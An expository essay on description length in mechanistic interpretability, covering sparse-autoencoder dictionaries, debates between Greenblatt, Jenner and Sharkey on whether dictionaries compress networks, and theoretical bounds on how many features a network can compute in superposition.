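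An SAE could have one latent for A and one for B, and use both when both are present. The average number of active latents (L0) is p_A + p_B, and the code takes H(p_A) + H(p_B) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a variable that is on with probability p. The SAE could instead have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. At most one is active at a time, so L0 falls to p_A + p_B − p_AB, where p_AB is the probability that both are present. The reconstruction is the same, and the code takes H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB) bits.

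The following figures apply these formulas to the case where A and B are each present on 10 per cent of tokens.

| A and B both present | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (uncorrelated) | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 8% | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting always lowers L0, but here it shortens the description only if the correlation between A and B is above about 0.16. Training an SAE for sparsity alone therefore rewards splitting even when it makes the description longer.

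The extra latent also needs a direction in the decoder, which would take 5,376 bits on GPT-2 small. At 8 per cent co-occurrence, the saving offsets this after about 21,000 tokens. At 2.5 per cent, that takes more than 7 million tokens, so a split may be worthwhile only on a large corpus.

These differences exist only because independent additivity requires each latent to be coded separately. Doing so wastes bits when latents are correlated, and giving their combination its own latent recovers some of the waste. A code that accounted for which latents occur together would be equally long with either dictionary, because both distinguish the same four states (neither, A alone, B alone and both).

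Arranging latents in a tree can also recover it. All birds are animals, so the sender can transmit "animal" first and "bird" only when "animal" is on. This always takes fewer bits than separate latents for birds and for other animals, although the saving can be tiny. If 10 per cent of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the code shrinks from 0.573 to 0.569 bits per token, while L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Ayonrinde and colleagues count such trees as independently additive because a reader can understand each tree without the others.

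Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, disagree with explanations of mixed latents that rely on correlation. They study dictionaries that are too narrow to give every concept its own latent, so a combined latent must replace another one. Their smallest example has three concepts and two latents, which may both be active at once. Replacing the latent for concept j with one for i and j together reduces the error exactly when j occurs more often with i than without it. If i is present on 60 per cent of inputs and independent of j, the combined latent is better even though the correlation is zero. If i and j are each present on 1 per cent of inputs and occur together on 0.4 per cent, the separate latent is better even though the correlation is about 0.39. This doesn't contradict the two-variable model, in which the combined latent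 is added without replacing another and the error stays the same.

A result from Mencattini and colleagues weakens the hope that shorter codes will have cleaner latents. They measure length by L0 and assume that sender and receiver already share the SAE's parameters. For orthogonal concepts, and with a few other simplifications, they prove that whenever the most accurate SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, an SAE with one concept per latent can match its accuracy only with a higher L0. Using description length instead of L0 doesn't solve the problem, because when two concepts are highly correlated, a single latent for both also gives a shorter description.

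They then checked common measures of interpretability against this trade-off, using published SAEs for Google's Gemma models. A faithful measure should show more mixing when L0 and error are both lower. None of the nine measures clearly passed, and one based on a language model's judgments of the latents' labels moved in the wrong direction in 89 per cent of comparisons for one type of SAE. However, the theorem is about the best possible SAE at each setting, while the check compared pairs of trained SAEs, so a measure could fail because the SAEs were poorly trained rather than because it tracks the wrong thing.

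### Dictionaries of blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) give a more complete accounting in *Structuring Sparsity*. They trained dictionaries on DINOv3, a vision model whose activation vectors also have 768 dimensions. Each dictionary entry is a block of b directions that switch on together, so it can represent a small region of activation space. An ordinary SAE is the case where b is 1. Their description length has four terms: which blocks are active, the numbers within those blocks, the part of the activation the blocks leave unexplained, and the dictionary's own description length divided by the number of tokens (here image patches) it serves.

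Blocks save bits mainly on the first term. Picking 48 active directions out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits, while picking the same number of directions as 16 blocks of three, out of 8,192 blocks, takes about 164. Larger blocks also leave less of the activation unexplained, but each active block requires more numbers.

Fel and colleagues compared 288 trained dictionaries at several levels of permitted error. In the design where the directions within a block are at right angles, and with 20 per cent of the variance allowed to be lost, blocks gave shorter codes than single directions at every width and sparsity. The best block size, b, was between 2 and 4. In another design, with fewer constraints on the directions, it was between 1 and 3, so single directions (b = 1) were sometimes as good as any block. Code length changed little near the best block size, and Fel and colleagues consider only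 the direction of the effect reliable. The study covers a single vision model, and the best block sizes may be different for language models.

It does suggest that some of the length of an SAE's code comes from the format. In InceptionV1, an older vision network, an SAE covered the possible orientations of a curve with many latents, each responding to a narrow range, while a single block covered them all.

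The fourth term makes the result depend strongly on the amount of data. Fel and colleagues count ½ log₂ N bits for each free number in the dictionary, where N is the number of patches. For 8,192 blocks of three directions, this comes to about 187 bits per patch if the dictionary is used for a million patches, which is more than the number of bits needed to identify the active blocks. If it is used for a billion, the total falls to 0.28 bits per patch.

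## Whether the thing explained is the network or its behaviour on data

These calculations are all about compressing activations, but people who complain that a dictionary is too large usually mean that it is larger than the network. In April 2024, AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Erik Jenner commented on Lee Sharkey's research agenda, Sparsify, that they doubted SAEs lead to short descriptions. Sharkey replied to Jenner that the thing to describe is the network together with the data it processes, which is much larger than the network alone.

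In his agenda, he had called for methods that best trade off the accuracy of a description against its length. He favoured SAEs partly because they keep few latents active on any one input. He hoped eventually to use them to build a "decompiled" network, a version of the original that computes directly with features and has no superposition.

### A manual as large as the model

Greenblatt argued that a full explanation of a network's behaviour can't be much smaller than the network. For a 10-terabyte model, he expected a manual of about 10 terabytes, or ten million books as long as *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might make the manual 100 times shorter, which still leaves 100,000 such books.

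His comment only links to the reasons, but the argument presumably runs as follows. A full explanation must let somebody predict the network's behaviour about as well as they could by running it, so the explanation could replace the network. Training has packed as much useful behaviour as it could into a fixed number of weights, and nobody knows how to get the same behaviour from a far smaller object. The explanation therefore can't be far smaller either.

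The claim about training is the weakest step. A commenter on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue that included Greenblatt, pointed out that engineers speed up models by replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations, which contain fewer numbers. So networks can be compressed somewhat, but that alone doesn't show that a manual could be 100 times shorter.

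Human concepts make a manual shorter for a different reason. The network has to store what capital cities are, whereas a manual can mention them without explanation, but only if the reader already knows what they are.

Greenblatt had earlier estimated a possible saving of up to 1,000 times, which gave a manual of at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, for a model with a trillion parameters. He assumed 10 bits per word, so the manual has a billion bits and the model a trillion, which is only one bit per parameter. At the more usual 16 bits per parameter, the same saving gives 1.6 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job would finish the shorter manual in a little over three years and the longer one in more than fifty. One bit per parameter isn't absurd, because a trained network may well contain much less information than its storage format allows. But the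 10-terabyte estimate counts the full storage size, so it would also have to shrink if we counted only the information.

Sharkey agreed that a 10-terabyte manual seemed reasonable. He suggested that AI systems could do most of the work, and that how much of the manual people need depends on their purpose. Detecting when a model's circuits for deception are active might mean explaining only 0.0001 per cent of the network, while a method that stays reliable when people train a network against it might require explaining nearly all of that network. By Greenblatt's conversion, 0.0001 per cent of the manual is ten books. That percentage was only an illustration, and someone would still have to work out which part of the manual to write.

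Greenblatt thought relying on AI labour was plausible and probably necessary. He still wanted people to acknowledge that a description can be "short" and "sparse" in the agenda's sense without being small in absolute terms.

### More latents and a higher loss

Jenner questioned whether SAEs shorten the description of a network. He took length to mean roughly the disk space that the parameters take up. An SAE adds latents, which makes the description longer by that measure. It also makes the description less accurate, because it raises the network's loss (its prediction error).

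Jenner considered two defences. One is to count only the latents active on a single input, but with enough latents every input could have its own. That description would be as sparse as possible, and nobody would learn anything from it. The other is to accept a higher loss in exchange for a shorter description. Jenner was more sympathetic to this, but pointed out that training a smaller model would also give a shorter description with a higher loss.

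Sharkey had already conceded part of the complaint about extra latents in his agenda. SAEs trained on artificial data with known features learned more latents than there were features when they used the common L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the latents' strengths. He also reported that SAEs trained to preserve what happens in the network's later layers, rather than the activations at a single layer, could explain the same amount of the network's function with fewer latents. Some of the excess therefore came from the training method, though these results don't show how much.

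The strength of the smaller-model objection to dictionaries depends on how much loss they add. In the 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt argued that even a small increase matters. Researchers often score an explanation of part of a network by substituting it for that part and measuring the loss. Replacing the part's output with its average scores zero, and the original network scores 100 per cent. On a similar scale for whole models, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4. By Greenblatt's rough estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98 per cent of its performance would predict text no better than the weaker GPT-3.5. He therefore put the threshold for explanations of large models at about 99 per cent.

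Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who took the other side in the dialogue, doubted that explanations need to be so accurate. Substituting an explanation for part of a network can disturb the rest for reasons largely unrelated to whether the explanation is right. He also suspected that GPT-4 is better than GPT-3.5 mainly in a few crucial places, rather than slightly better everywhere. His best example of an explanation that held across ordinary text covered a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention sublayer) in GPT-2 small. That explanation recovered 77 per cent of the head's effect on the loss, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40 per cent. If Greenblatt's threshold is right, a smaller model would easily have beaten the explanations of that time on both length and loss.

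But a smaller model with the same loss as a larger one may reach its answers by a different method, so matching the loss doesn't make it a description of the larger model. A dictionary is at least a testable account of the original network's intermediate steps, since people can change a latent and check whether the effect is as predicted. This is a good answer to Jenner's objection, but it means that to compare descriptions we need to measure how well their intermediate steps match the network's, as well as their loss and length.

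### The network together with its data

Sharkey's main reply starts from computation in superposition. A linear network applies the same map to every input, but a network that computes in superposition can do different computations depending on which features are active. He concluded that we can't understand such a network from the network alone, and that we want to understand its behaviour on a dataset. He took the network and dataset together to be much larger than the network. A description can then be larger than the network and still compress the two together.

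He used this to answer the point about giving each input its own latent. A dictionary with one latent per input grows with the dataset, whereas a description made of reusable circuits can cover a new input by combining existing circuits in a new way. For example, a dictionary of 1,000 circuits, with ten active at a time, can describe about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations.

With reusable parts, each new input adds a short record instead of a whole new dictionary entry, but the description of the pair still grows with the data. In this example, recording which ten circuits are active on each input takes about 78 bits if all combinations are equally likely. Jenner assumed that Sharkey would also want to compress these records, perhaps by grouping similar inputs, since otherwise their total length would be proportional to the size of the dataset.

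Sharkey also rejected the comparison with a smaller model. He argued that if a smaller network performs just as well, it presumably does more of its computation in superposition, and the description of the pair is basically unchanged. This doesn't quite answer Jenner, who had been talking about a smaller model with a higher loss. Such a model probably computes less, so a description of its behaviour could be shorter too. Sharkey didn't explain in his reply why a dictionary that loses accuracy is a better short description than a small model that loses the same amount.

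Even when the two networks perform equally well, his conclusion holds only if they compute much the same features. They might not, because networks can reach the same loss in different ways. If they do compute the same features, the length of a feature-level description depends mainly on the task and very little on how many weights a network uses to perform it, so we would have no reason to expect the description to be smaller than the network, or to shrink when the network does.

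### Adding the sizes or multiplying them

One commenter objected that the pair of network and dataset is larger than the network only by a constant factor. Developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio meant to get the most out of a fixed amount of computing power. Sharkey replied that he thought of the pair's size as the network's size multiplied by the dataset's, because a mathematical description of the pair, as he understood it, lists how each piece of data interacts with each weight to produce each activation.

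They were measuring different objects. The table shows both for a network with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text. It assumes 16 bits for each weight or product, 15.6 bits per token and one multiplication per weight per token.

| What is stored | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 |
| Training text | 39 |
| Network and text | 41 |
| Every product computed while running the network on the text | 40 billion |

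If both the network and the text double in size, the first three numbers double and the last one quadruples. Sharkey was right that a record of the computation grows with the product of the two sizes. But that record is the straightforward explanation from earlier, applied to every token in the dataset, and nearly anything is short compared with it. Storing the network and the text side by side takes about a billionth of the space. A dictionary could be thousands of times larger than the network and still look like an enormous compression beside that record.

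Storing the network and the dataset side by side gives a stricter baseline, but about 95 per cent of it is text. Deleting the whole network would shorten the pair by only 5 per cent, while an ordinary text compressor would save far more without describing the network. If the network was trained on this dataset, the shortest description of the dataset needs only the training script and the random seed added to it to describe the network too.

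Another commenter asked whether a description of the network and dataset together might be a model that takes a prompt's number in the dataset and then behaves as the original network would on that prompt. This is more precise than the other proposals in the thread. The obvious way to build such a model is to store the prompts alongside the network, so its size is again the size of the network plus the size of the dataset.

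The commenter who proposed the constant factor also suggested that understanding behaviour on the training data would be enough to understand everything that training had taught the model. Sharkey roughly agreed with the spirit of this. The suggestion gives a reason to care about the dataset even if the pair is only about twenty times larger than the network. But it doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data, and people often want an explanation to predict what a network will do on those.

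### Whether the responses are new information

As in the earlier comparison for GPT-2, the network and the text determine every activation, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the 40-billion-gigabyte record of activations exceeds that of the network and text together by at most a small constant. The activations therefore contain no additional information for a dictionary to compress.

Sharkey's view makes more sense if it is about effort. People can't foresee what a network will do on billions of tokens, even if the weights and the text already determine its responses. A list of reusable parts, with a record of when each is active, could save them from examining every case separately, much as a written derivation helps someone who already has the axioms. Counting bits doesn't measure that saving in effort.

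Jenner suggested measuring the length of the shortest *efficiently runnable* program that outputs the parameters, which takes some account of computational effort. Unlike counting disk space, this would not penalise simple repetition. He said he had no idea how dictionaries would score on it.

A similar disagreement had come up in the comments on the 2023 dialogue. One commenter wanted a summary of a layer to be a fixed set of variables, fewer than the layer's dimensions, and complained that SAEs do nearly the opposite by making the representation larger. Another replied that only a few of the latents matter on any given input, and that a large total is unavoidable with superposition. Both are right, but the first was counting the variables the summary needs to cover every input, while the second was counting those it needs for one.

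The first commenter added that encoding the latents in fewer variables than the layer has would amount to undoing the SAE and then compressing the activations some other way. This claim seems too strong, since a list of the active latents and their strengths can already be a shorter code than the raw activations.

### What may count as a part

After Sharkey explained further, Jenner summarised the position, and Sharkey accepted the summary. According to the summary, an SAE does not itself describe the pair, and as a description of the network alone it is *longer* than one based on neurons. But someone who has divided the network into parts can describe the pair by listing which parts are active on each input, and SAEs are supposed to keep that list short. Sharkey's only qualification was that these descriptions are mathematical, not semantic.

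The dictionary is part of the description of the network and makes that description longer. Any overall compression therefore has to come from the lists of active latents, which are left out when people compare the number of weights in an SAE with the number in the network.

Jenner still didn't think that "parts", "active" and "compress" had clear meanings, and he suspected that the argument depended mostly on them. If the whole network may count as one part, that part is always active and there is nothing to list. If every input may have its own part, the list for each input has one item. Both lists are very short, but neither is useful. Sharkey measured a mathematical description by the set of objects it uses, but that doesn't settle which objects are allowed or how complicated each one may be.

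Jenner tried three formal definitions, none of which he expected to work:

- Any program that approximately outputs the network and the dataset counts as a description. An SAE would almost certainly lose to a short program of this kind, though he admitted that the comparison would be unfair.
- A description is a fixed graph of linear maps, and its length is the number of parameters. He guessed that Sharkey would object that this doesn't explain the dataset, but he couldn't see in what sense SAEs did.
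- A description is a circuit of arithmetic operations that approximates the network on the dataset, and its length is the number of connections.

He thought the last was the best attempt, because a dictionary could have an advantage if each latent depended on only a few others. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights, so a decompiled version with 25,000 latents after the MLP would have fewer connections than the original only if each of those latents depended, on average, on fewer than 189 of the latents before it. Jenner doubted that SAEs would have fewer connections than even the original network, let alone one pruned of its less useful weights, but nobody in the exchange had measured this.

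Sharkey said he had no formal definition beyond the intuitive notion and wasn't well placed to produce one in terms of Turing machines or Kolmogorov complexity. Another participant, Jason Gross, proposed defining an explanation as a formal proof. Sharkey and Jenner ended their discussion without agreeing on a definition.

Sharkey's later work addresses the two sides of the pair separately. *Interpretability as Compression*, which he first posted with Ayonrinde and colleagues in August 2024, proposes a measure of length that applies to activations rather than to the pair, but its requirement of independent additivity limits what can count as a part. Another paper he co-wrote, posted the next day, argues that SAE latents are not atomic, so even a satisfactory dictionary might not contain the smallest parts.

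By January 2025 he was working on a method that divides up the weights of the network itself, still with the aim of finding a short description. Filan (2025) interviewed him in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP about the resulting paper on attribution-based parameter decomposition, which has "Minimizing Mechanistic Description Length" in its title.

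## How many features a network of a given size can compute

Sharkey's reply to Jenner relied on computation in superposition, but he gave no figure for how much of it a network can do. Two groups published mathematical results on this later in 2024, for simple logical tasks rather than language. A layer of modest width can store a huge number of features, but computing new ones requires a far larger network if it must be able to compute whichever ones we choose.

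### Storing features

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of directions with little overlap in a space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

We can get a rough figure by giving each feature a random direction in a layer of n neurons, with every coordinate equal to +1/√n or −1/√n. A standard bound on sums of random signs shows that about e^(nε²/4) such directions can fit in the layer with no two having a dot product larger than ε in absolute value. With 2,200 neurons and an ε of 0.2, this is about 3.6 billion directions, and doubling the width squares the number. If at most two features are active, each with strength 1, the dot product of the layer's activations with a feature's direction is at least 0.8 when that feature is on and at most 0.4 when it is off, so a threshold of 0.5 always separates the two cases.

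Such a layer only holds values. To compute new features from old ones, a network must also record in its weights which old features go into each new one. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024; ICLR 2026), Adler and Shavit worked out how many bits this record takes and found that, for the tasks they studied, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

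### Counting the possible tasks

The main task has m inputs, each of which is on or off. An ordered list specifies m′ pairs of inputs, and for each pair the network must output whether both are on (their logical AND). A single architecture must work for every possible list, and only its parameters may change from one list to another.

Any two lists require different outputs on at least one input. If the same parameters served for both, the network would be wrong about one of them, so every list needs its own setting of the parameters. There are N = m(m − 1)/2 pairs to choose from, so the number of lists is

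N × (N − 1) × … × (N − m′ + 1)

Parameters with b bits have only 2ᵇ settings, so b must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists. A few lists may have shorter settings, but as with Kolmogorov complexity, fewer than one in a thousand can have a setting more than ten bits shorter than this minimum. Each set of pairs can be ordered in m′! ways, and these orderings alone require on the order of m′ log m′ bits.

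The argument makes no assumptions about the architecture, so it holds for any activation function and for systems that aren't neural networks. It holds whether or not the features are in superposition. It also holds for a written explanation, if a reader is supposed to be able to work out every output from it.

With a million inputs and a million ANDs, N is about 5 × 10¹¹, so each AND takes about 38.9 bits to specify and the whole list takes about 39 million bits. Holding that many bits takes 4.9 million 8-bit parameters, which is one square matrix about 2,200 wide, or four layers each half as wide. Writing down the two inputs of every AND, at 20 bits per input, takes 40 million bits, so the weights can't be much more compact than a plain list of the circuit.

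The requirement is lower if the outputs may come in any order. A million items can be ordered in 1,000,000! ways, and not having to specify one saves about 18.5 million bits. That leaves about 20 million bits, or a matrix about 1,600 wide. The lower figure is probably more relevant for one layer of a trained network, because there is no obvious reason a given new feature must have a particular direction. Later layers have to match whatever directions the first one uses.

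More generally, a layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights. If the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are fixed, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′), which gives the limit of n²/log n features. In the example, the 2,200 neurons that could store billions of features can compute about a million. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 4.7 million weights. At 8 bits per weight, and assuming as many inputs as outputs, it could compute every possible list of ANDs only up to a length of about 970,000. This is still almost forty times the 25,000 latents in a common dictionary for that model.

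### Allowing for mistakes

A real network makes mistakes, and two lists that differ on only one input could share a setting if the network may be wrong about that input. Random mistakes don't matter much, since running the network repeatedly and taking the most frequent answer corrects most of them. The harder case is a network that gets the same inputs wrong on every run, where those inputs are a fraction ε of the total.

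To deal with this, Adler and Shavit count only tasks that differ from one another on more than 2ε of the inputs. The network's answers agree with the intended task on at least 1 − ε of the inputs, so they disagree with every other task in the set on more than ε. The intended task is therefore always the closest match, and we can recover it from the parameters. Error-correcting codes work the same way: valid messages differ in so many symbols that a few errors can't turn one into another.

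The choice of test inputs also matters. In the example, two randomly chosen active inputs switch on one of the million ANDs only about once in 500,000 tries, so a network with no parameters that always output "off" would be right almost every time. Adler and Shavit instead test the network only on the m′ inputs that each switch on exactly one AND.

The proof keeps the set of pairs fixed and varies only the order of the outputs. At least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orders differ enough to count as distinct. For a million ANDs, the requirement is 18.5 million bits if the network makes no mistakes and 14.5 million if it gets 10 per cent of the test inputs wrong. Allowing those mistakes therefore lowers the requirement by only about a fifth.

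The result is much weaker if mistakes are allowed and the order is also free. Adler and Shavit show that the number of bits must still grow in proportion to m′ for error rates below one in eight, but the constant in their proof is only about 0.18 bits per AND, or 180,000 bits for a million ANDs. The true requirement may be much higher.

### A channel for each AND

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their lower bound. They first assign each input feature a small random set of neurons, and an active feature adds 1 to every neuron in its set. To recover a feature, they average over its set, which gives 1 if only that feature is active and close to 0 if only others are, because two random sets rarely share many neurons.

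The network then computes each AND in its own channel, another random set of neurons. Each input that is on adds 1 to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron has a bias of −1. The sum is 1 if both inputs are on, 0 if one is on and −1 if neither is. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and averaging over the channel gives the AND. A last step writes the result into a new random code for the next layer.

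Reading features out and routing them to their channels are both linear steps, so their matrices can be multiplied together beforehand. The finished network therefore uses only n × n matrices and never holds the million-entry vector that reading out all the inputs separately would require.

Channels interfere if an input belongs to too many ANDs. Such an input feeds a large share of the neurons, so two of them will often overlap by chance in neurons unrelated to their own AND. The method works for inputs in up to about m′^(1/4) ANDs, or about 32 in the example. Each input used more often than that gets one random set of neurons, which all its ANDs share. There is room for this because only a limited number of inputs can be used so heavily. ANDs that combine a heavily used input with a less used one need a third method, which includes an extra gate that detects when two heavily used inputs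 are active.

Together, these methods compute any list of m′ ANDs with on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers, provided that at most two inputs are active. This number of neurons exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(log m′), about 4.5 for a million ANDs, although the constant factors these formulas omit could make the gap larger. The random choices occasionally fail, but one can test every pair of inputs in advance and redraw the choices if any test fails. The resulting networks make no mistakes, so many can be chained without errors building up. Shi and colleagues describe a later study that found similar channels in small networks trained on sparse ANDs.

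### Every pair at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) chose a task that looks much harder, computing the AND of every pair of inputs. A million inputs give about 500 billion ANDs.

In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it is active whenever at least two inputs in its subset are on. Averaging all the neurons that read both inputs of a pair gives approximately the AND of that pair. Other active inputs can also switch on some of these neurons, but if few inputs are on, the resulting error is small. If the m inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer needs only about √m neurons, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the permitted error.

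Since the number of outputs, m′, is about m²/2, √m is roughly the fourth root of m′. Adler and Shavit's lower bound is roughly the square root of m′, so this layer seems to be far smaller than their proof allows. Shi and colleagues explain that the results don't contradict each other, because computing every pair is a single fixed task. With only one possible task, the parameters don't have to specify which task to perform, so the count gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

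A network can represent features of a task even when its weights contain no information about that task. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer MLP with random weights represents the AND of every pair of input features, in the sense that a suitable linear readout can recover each AND. They conclude that finding a feature with such a readout, or with an SAE, doesn't show that the network uses it.

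The opposite case is a network that only rearranges its inputs. It computes no new features, but it needs 18.5 million bits to be able to perform any rearrangement of a million features. The number of bits needed therefore depends on how many different wirings the network must be able to implement, and the number of features matters only to the extent that each one adds possible wirings.

If a later layer uses an arbitrary million of the 500 billion ANDs, its weights must specify which ones, and that takes the same 20 million bits as before. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. This is reasonable for features with arbitrary wiring, but not for everything a readout could find in the activations.

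### Why the published exponents differ

The readouts of Hänni and colleagues are approximate, and if one such layer feeds another, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. They therefore add an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs to bring the values back towards 0 and 1. This works for up to about n^1.5 features, so a network n neurons wide can emulate a Boolean circuit about n^1.5 wide on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, using twice as many layers as the circuit. Shi and colleagues point out that the published argument is only a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Hänni and colleagues also estimate informally that networks can compute with about n² features, but this is not a theorem either.

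There is some weak evidence that a real language model corrects errors. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which slightly altering the activations barely changed the output, as if each activation vector were surrounded by a plateau.

The gap between n^1.5 and nearly n² is large. Without logarithmic factors, 10,000 neurons could handle a million features according to the first and 100 million according to the second. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, attribute the difference to how the features are read. If F features share n neurons, any linear readout, scaled so that each feature reads as 1 when it is on alone, picks up interference from the others. The root mean square of that interference is at least

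√( (F − n) / (n(F − 1)) )

which is about 1/√n when F is much larger than n. For a million features in 2,200 neurons, this comes to about 2 per cent of the strength of another active feature. No linear readout can avoid it. A threshold can remove it completely, as long as the total interference stays below one half. Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage, so nothing accumulates, whereas the construction of Hänni and colleagues carries approximate values forward and depends on keeping them accurate.

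Shi and colleagues don't think this accounts for all the differences. Applying a threshold to a linear readout whose error is always below one half also gives exact answers. The results also differ in the task, the number of layers, the number of active inputs and the share of inputs on which the network has to be right.

| What the network has to do | Neurons needed |
|---|---|
| Store m′ features | log m′ |
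| Compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs (Adler and Shavit's lower bound) | √(m′ log m′) |
| The same (Adler and Shavit's construction) | √m′ × log m′ |
| Compute the ANDs of all pairs, m′ in total (Hänni and colleagues) | about m′^(1/4) |
| Emulate any sparse circuit m′ wide (Hänni and colleagues) | about m′^(2/3) |

The table leaves out constants and, in the last two rows, logarithmic factors and the effects of accuracy and sparsity.

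Their objection seems right for the all-pairs result, which has a smaller exponent because the task is fixed. The explanation by Borobia and colleagues is more plausible for deep circuits, where the wiring is free in both constructions. But the figures for deep circuits don't conflict, because a width of m′^(2/3) is above the lower bound. The construction of Hänni and colleagues is less compact in this respect.

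Its width also grows more slowly with the number of active features, k. It grows with k², while Adler and Shavit's grows with k × 2ᵏ and a further logarithmic factor. When k is 10, k² is 100 and k × 2ᵏ is 10,240.

### From logical tasks to trained networks

The dependence on k seriously limits both constructions. For a circuit a million features wide with ten of them active, ignoring constants and logarithms, the construction for deep circuits needs 10,000 × 100 = 1 million neurons, and the one with channels needs 1,000 × 10,240, or about 10 million. Neither uses fewer neurons than a network with one neuron per feature. If language models compute in superposition with as many active features as SAEs have active latents (usually ten or more), they probably need more efficient methods or tasks with more convenient structure. The lower bound isn't affected, because it already holds with two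 active inputs.

All these results also concern features that are either on or off, while the features of a language model may vary in degree. Many of the formulas are informative only for enormous networks. For example, if the all-pairs layer receives its inputs on separate lines, its width grows only with the eighth power of log m, but Shi and colleagues put that power at about 25 billion for a million inputs.

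Training may not find solutions like these. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which a network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. The first network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. A second study found that the set-up had mixed the inputs into the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. A third study trained networks without the mixing. With the usual squared error, they handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, they spread each input over 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 inputs.

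Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the loss in 400 small networks. At the largest width, with 800 features in 400 neurons, a linear rule could typically detect any feature with up to ten active at once if the network was trained on the fourth power of the error, but with only one active if it was trained on squared error. Random directions without any training allowed eight, so training on the fourth power improved only slightly on chance here.

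The lower bound is hardest to apply to a single trained network, because it is the number of bits an architecture needs to be able to perform *every* task in a large family. A single task may have a much shorter description, as the all-pairs example shows. Adler and Shavit also interpret their result as a limit on model compression, but Shi and colleagues object that this would first require showing that the model's task and parameters meet the assumptions of the proof.

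Adler and Shavit suggest one way to extend the bound to language models. If training the same architecture on any two sufficiently different orderings of a text's words produced models that behave differently, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits for a text of r words. They don't prove this assumption, and it can't hold at the usual ratio of text to parameters. At roughly 10 bits per token, a figure that accounts for repeated words, distinguishing the orderings of 20 billion tokens would take about 200 billion bits. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has only 16 billion bits, so many of those orderings would have to produce models that behave alike.

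## Why the dictionary is larger than the circuits it describes

The limit on how many features a layer can compute also gives an estimate of how large a dictionary for that layer could become. The estimate is derived from Adler and Shavit's lower bound and some counting, and nobody has measured it in a trained network.

### A direction for every feature

The bound limits a layer of width n to computing at most about n²/log n features. A dense dictionary stores a direction of n numbers for each feature, so a dictionary of that many features contains about n³/log n numbers. The layer has n² weights, so the dictionary is about n/log n times as large, and this ratio grows with n.

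In the earlier example, a layer 2,200 wide has just enough bits to specify a million ANDs. Their directions take 2.2 billion numbers, about 450 times the layer's roughly 4.9 million weights. (The formula leaves out constant factors, which the example includes.) This ratio equals the number of features per neuron, because F directions of n numbers each, divided by n² weights, is F/n. An SAE or transcoder also has an encoder, which doubles the ratio to about 900.

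These figures are probably too high for real networks. They are for the smallest layer the bound allows, which nobody knows how to build. Adler and Shavit's own construction needs about 20,000 neurons for a million ANDs, ignoring constants, or 50 features per neuron. More complicated wiring also lowers the ratio. If each new feature could depend on any ten of the million inputs, specifying it would take about 178 bits instead of 39. The layer could then compute at most 220,000 features, and the ratio would be about 100.

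For an MLP in GPT-2 small, a decoder at the earlier limit of 970,000 features would have 745 million numbers, about 160 times as many as the MLP has weights. A decoder with 25,000 latents has only about four times as many.

Covering a whole network makes the list even longer, because features can stay in the residual stream after the layer that computed them. Suppose each of twelve layers adds the same number of features and none disappear. Separate dictionaries for each layer then need 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 sets of entries to describe twelve sets of features. A cross-layer transcoder lists each feature once but gives it an output direction for its own layer and every later one, so it also has 78 sets of decoder directions.

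### The wiring list

The circuit itself is much shorter than its dictionary. Its wiring list, which names the two inputs of each AND, takes about m′ log m′ bits, the same order as the weights. The excess comes from writing out every direction in full:

| What one writes down for a million ANDs | Bits |
|---|---|
| The layer's weights, at 8 bits each | 39 million |
| The two inputs of each AND | 40 million |
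| A set of 20 neurons for each AND | 161 million |
| A direction for each AND, at 1 bit per number | 2.2 billion |
| A direction for each AND, at 8 bits per number | 17.6 billion |

The third row applies if every feature uses only a small set of neurons (a sparse code). There are about 2¹⁶¹ ways to choose 20 neurons out of 2,200, so specifying each set takes about 161 bits.

The directions must have a shorter description, because the weights contain only 39 million bits and can't determine a million independent directions with 2,200 numbers each. Anyone who has the weights and the wiring list can recompute a direction by running the layer on inputs that switch the feature on and averaging the activations. By Kolmogorov's measure, the directions add almost nothing to the length of the description. But this method uses the whole network, so it doesn't help someone who wants an explanation simpler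 than the network.

Adler and Shavit's construction has a better rule, which determines the weights from the wiring list and some random sets of neurons. A random number generator can reproduce all the sets from one seed, so the wiring list, the seed and a short program would describe the entire network in little more than 40 million bits. A trained network doesn't come with such a description, and we have to find out whether its directions are regular enough to allow one.

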